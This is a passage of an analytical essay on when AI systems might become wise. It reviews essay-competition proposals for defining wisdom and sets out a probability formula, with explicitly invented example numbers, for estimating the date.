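Cotton-Barratt also suggested testing models on philosophical questions while holding back the answers. Researchers could try something similar with old decisions. They could give a model a family's file from 2005, as it stood on the day the family had to decide whether to keep a parent at home, and hide what happened next. Researchers then wouldn't have to wait decades for the results. But the file would show the results of only the option the family chose, and families who kept a parent at home probably differed from those who didn't, for instance by having a daughter who lived nearby. The model also must not have seen the files in training.

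The competition drew 90 entries. One of the winners, Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, offered the most formal definition. Ruthenis starts with the rules of thumb that people use to get what they want. If X stands for the causes of some outcome Y, such a rule works backwards from the outcome to an action that should bring it about, which Ruthenis writes as Y → X. Wisdom takes the whole rule and predicts what really happens to someone who follows it:

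(Y → X) → Y

Ruthenis gives the example of someone reading in bed at one in the morning with an early appointment. One more chapter will make no real difference to how tired they are, so they read on, and they reason the same way after every chapter until it is 6:40. A week later they have another book, and one more chapter looks just as harmless. A merely smart person reads it, but a wise person remembers where this reasoning led last time and turns off the light. Joan may be making a similar mistake if every Sunday she puts off settling her father's future until next week, when she expects to be less tired.

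This part of wisdom can be tested. For example, a machine that organises carers could predict the error in its own estimates of their travel times, and someone could check that prediction against the logged times. This ability is also close to the metacognition that Johnson and colleagues think AI lacks.

However, the definition leaves out a good deal. David Manley, a philosopher who helped judge the competition, thought it described one thing wise people characteristically do rather than wisdom as a whole. Another judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, complained that Ruthenis made many claims without arguing for them. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* prints both comments, which mostly concern a draft that Ruthenis later revised. Ruthenis also calls parts of the formal model "fairly shaky".

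A more basic weakness is that the formula doesn't cover which outcomes are worth wanting. A swindler who knows that he always gets greedy on the third visit, and so stops after two, is wise by this definition. Ruthenis similarly accepts that a very capable machine told to make as much money as possible by any means would carry out the order skilfully but would not question it unless its designers had built it to.

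Rudolf Laine won the top prize for a different idea. He distinguishes between solving a problem by searching through options on the spot and relying on work others have already done, such as a recipe refined over generations. He thinks much of wisdom consists of relying on earlier work. Language models also rely on it, since training packs a vast amount of past human effort into them. Manley objected that following tradition can be wise or superstitious, depending on whether the follower knows why the tradition works. A test based on Laine's idea would therefore need to check whether a model can tell when old advice no longer applies.

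In a more practical entry, Gabriel Recchia proposed collecting examples of skills related to wisdom, such as spotting errors and misleading statements, to train models and to draw out abilities they already have. Researchers could start on this immediately, though Nguyen pointed out that Recchia's essay had not examined whether more data would help with wisdom at all.

These proposals supply tests for parts of wisdom, but none provides a threshold for wisdom as a whole. A forecaster could reasonably estimate separately when machines might match humans on each part.

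### Four hypotheses about timing

Cotton-Barratt thought that as AI systems become smarter, their capacity for wisdom might or might not keep up. If we also distinguish between advice, agency and living wisely, we get four hypotheses.

Machines might become wise as their general ability improves. The best argument for this comes from Ruthenis, who describes wisdom as "an additional trick for making correct plans or inferences". A system that plans years ahead will get better results if it accounts for how its plans tend to fail, so a capable system has a reason to become wise whatever its goals are. Ruthenis also thinks it could work out most of what it needs by reasoning, with little practical experience. The best reason for doubt is that general ability and judgement have not been closely correlated so far. Models with equal scores on standard benchmarks can differ a lot in open-ended work,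 and models' moral reasoning on *MoReBench* had almost no correlation with their mathematics. Ruthenis's argument also covers only skill in reaching goals, so it gives no reason to expect the goals to be good.

Machine wisdom could also come later than human-level AI, because feedback on wisdom is so weak. Ruthenis observes that people usually become wise about a subject only after dealing with it for a long time. A human-level AI could not speed this up much, because it would still have to wait a year to see how a year of someone's life turns out. The main objection is that people get the same weak feedback, so a machine could match them without better feedback. A human-level AI could also help design better training. Chris Leong, another prize-winner, thinks a "wisdom explosion" is plausible, by analogy with an intelligence explosion. If wise systems helped build wiser ones, the delay could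 be short.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans within a certain time after machines could do every task. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. These answers are only a loose guide to how long wisdom might lag behind other abilities, because the question concerned ability in general, and exceeding people by a wide margin is harder than matching them. But they show that many researchers don't expect AI to become vastly better than humans as soon as it can do every task.

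Wise advice might instead come before human-level AI. A single written reply from a model already compares well with advice from strangers and one newspaper ethicist, and an adviser doesn't have to provide physical care or run a household for months. But those comparisons relied on raters' impressions. If models do much worse than a counsellor who has time to ask questions, wise advice may not come before human-level AI.

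Finally, a machine might never live wisely. If it has no life that can go well or badly, it has no life to manage wisely, and greater ability won't change that. This is a stronger reason for "never" than any current weakness of AI, because engineers usually fix weaknesses. But the argument is uncertain, because nobody knows whether a machine could have experiences, or whether a life needs them to go well.

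Several of these hypotheses could be true together. For example, machines might give wise advice early, become wise agents several years after human-level AI, and never live wisely.

### A method for estimating the date

To combine all this, someone has to choose one sense of wisdom and one human standard, and then estimate three things:

chance of wisdom by year t = q × Σ P(human-level AI in year s) × P(lag is at most t − s), summed over all years s

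Here q is the chance that a machine can ever be wise in the chosen sense. The middle term is a forecast of AI, with a probability for each year. The last term is the chance that the lag is short enough for wisdom to arrive by year t, assuming machine wisdom is possible. Doubts about whether it is possible belong only in q, because including them in the lag would count them twice.

Suppose the question is whether a machine will be a wise agent, at the level of a good professional carer, by 2035. All the numbers here are invented to show the method. Someone gives a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2030, and a 60% chance that the lag is then short enough. They give another 20% to its arriving between 2031 and 2035, with a 30% chance that the lag is short enough, since less time would be left. If the lag can't be negative, AI that arrives after 2035 adds nothing:

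0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36

If q is 0.9, the chance of machine wisdom by 2035 is about 32%. Someone who thinks a wise agent must have feelings, and who doubts that machines can have them, might set q at 0.2, which makes the chance about 7%.

How much do the AI dates matter by comparison? The next table keeps the same chances for the lag and changes the other inputs:

| Chance of human-level AI | Wisdom by 2035 if q = 0.9 | Wisdom by 2035 if q = 0.2 |
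|---|---|---|
| 90% by 2030, 5% in 2031–2035 | 50% | 11% |
| 50% by 2030, 20% in 2031–2035 | 32% | 7% |
| 20% by 2030, 20% in 2031–2035 | 16% | 4% |

Someone who is almost certain of human-level AI by 2030 but has a demanding definition of wisdom gets 11%. Someone who thinks human-level AI will probably take longer but has a less demanding definition gets 16%. Across this range, the definition changes the answer by a factor of 4.5 and the AI dates change it by a factor of about three. But someone who gave human-level AI only a 5% chance in each period would get 4% even with q at 0.9, and for them the AI date would matter most.

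The definition can change the lag too. For wise advice at the level of a trained counsellor, the lag may be negative, so the sum has to include futures in which human-level AI comes after 2035. Suppose the chance that advice is good enough by 2035 is 90% in each of the first two periods and 50% if human-level AI comes later:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

With q at 0.9, that gives about 70%. The same AI forecast gives 70%, 32% or 7%, depending on what the person means by a wise machine, so two people who disagree about the year should compare definitions before they argue about hardware.

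The record of past forecasts suggests repeating the calculation with dates from more than one group, since nobody can tell in advance whose are best. Researchers have tended to forecast progress in language too late and in robotics too early. A machine adviser works almost entirely in language, so its date should probably be earlier than a general forecast implies, while a machine that has to lift and wash people may take longer.

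The lag may also depend on how human-level AI arrives. If it comes suddenly because AI has automated its own research, systems may improve at everything very quickly, or developers may have had no time to follow up on the advice that earlier models gave. The formula can account for this with a separate lag for each period, as in the example, but it doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Observations that should change the estimate

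Several things that researchers could observe in the next few years would bear on one input or another:

| Observation | What it should change |
|---|---|
| A year after a hard decision, families who consulted a model are as glad of the choice as similar families who saw a good counsellor | A higher chance that wise advice is already here or close |
| Raters like each new model's advice more, but the people who follow it are no gladder a year later | A lower chance for advice, since the models may only be getting more pleasing |
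| A model trained further on mathematics alone also gives better advice | A shorter lag, because wisdom would seem to come with general ability |
| New models keep gaining on benchmarks but still can't tell which findings matter in open-ended work | A longer lag |
| An agent manages budgets and carers for months, and reports its own mistakes without being asked | A shorter lag for wise agency, and a higher q for anyone who doubted it was possible |
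| Researchers agree on a test of whether a machine has experiences | A higher or lower q for living wisely, depending on the result |
| AI replaces the best human AI researchers in 2027, or clearly fails to | An earlier or later date for human-level AI |

Another famous proof should change only the last of these inputs, and only slightly, because forecasters have already accounted for the autumn's results.

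How much an observation should change an estimate depends on how much more likely the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a trial finds that agents manage old people's care well for a year, and that this result is three times as likely if the lag is short as if it is long. In the example for 2035, a 60% chance of a short enough lag means odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by three gives 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. The 30% chance for the later period rises to about 56% in the same way. With q still at 0.9, the chance of a wise agent by 2035 rises from 32% to about 47%. With q at 0.2, it rises only from 7% to about 10%, so a successful trial would do little to raise the estimate of someone who doubts that a machine can be wise at all, unless it also reduced that doubt.
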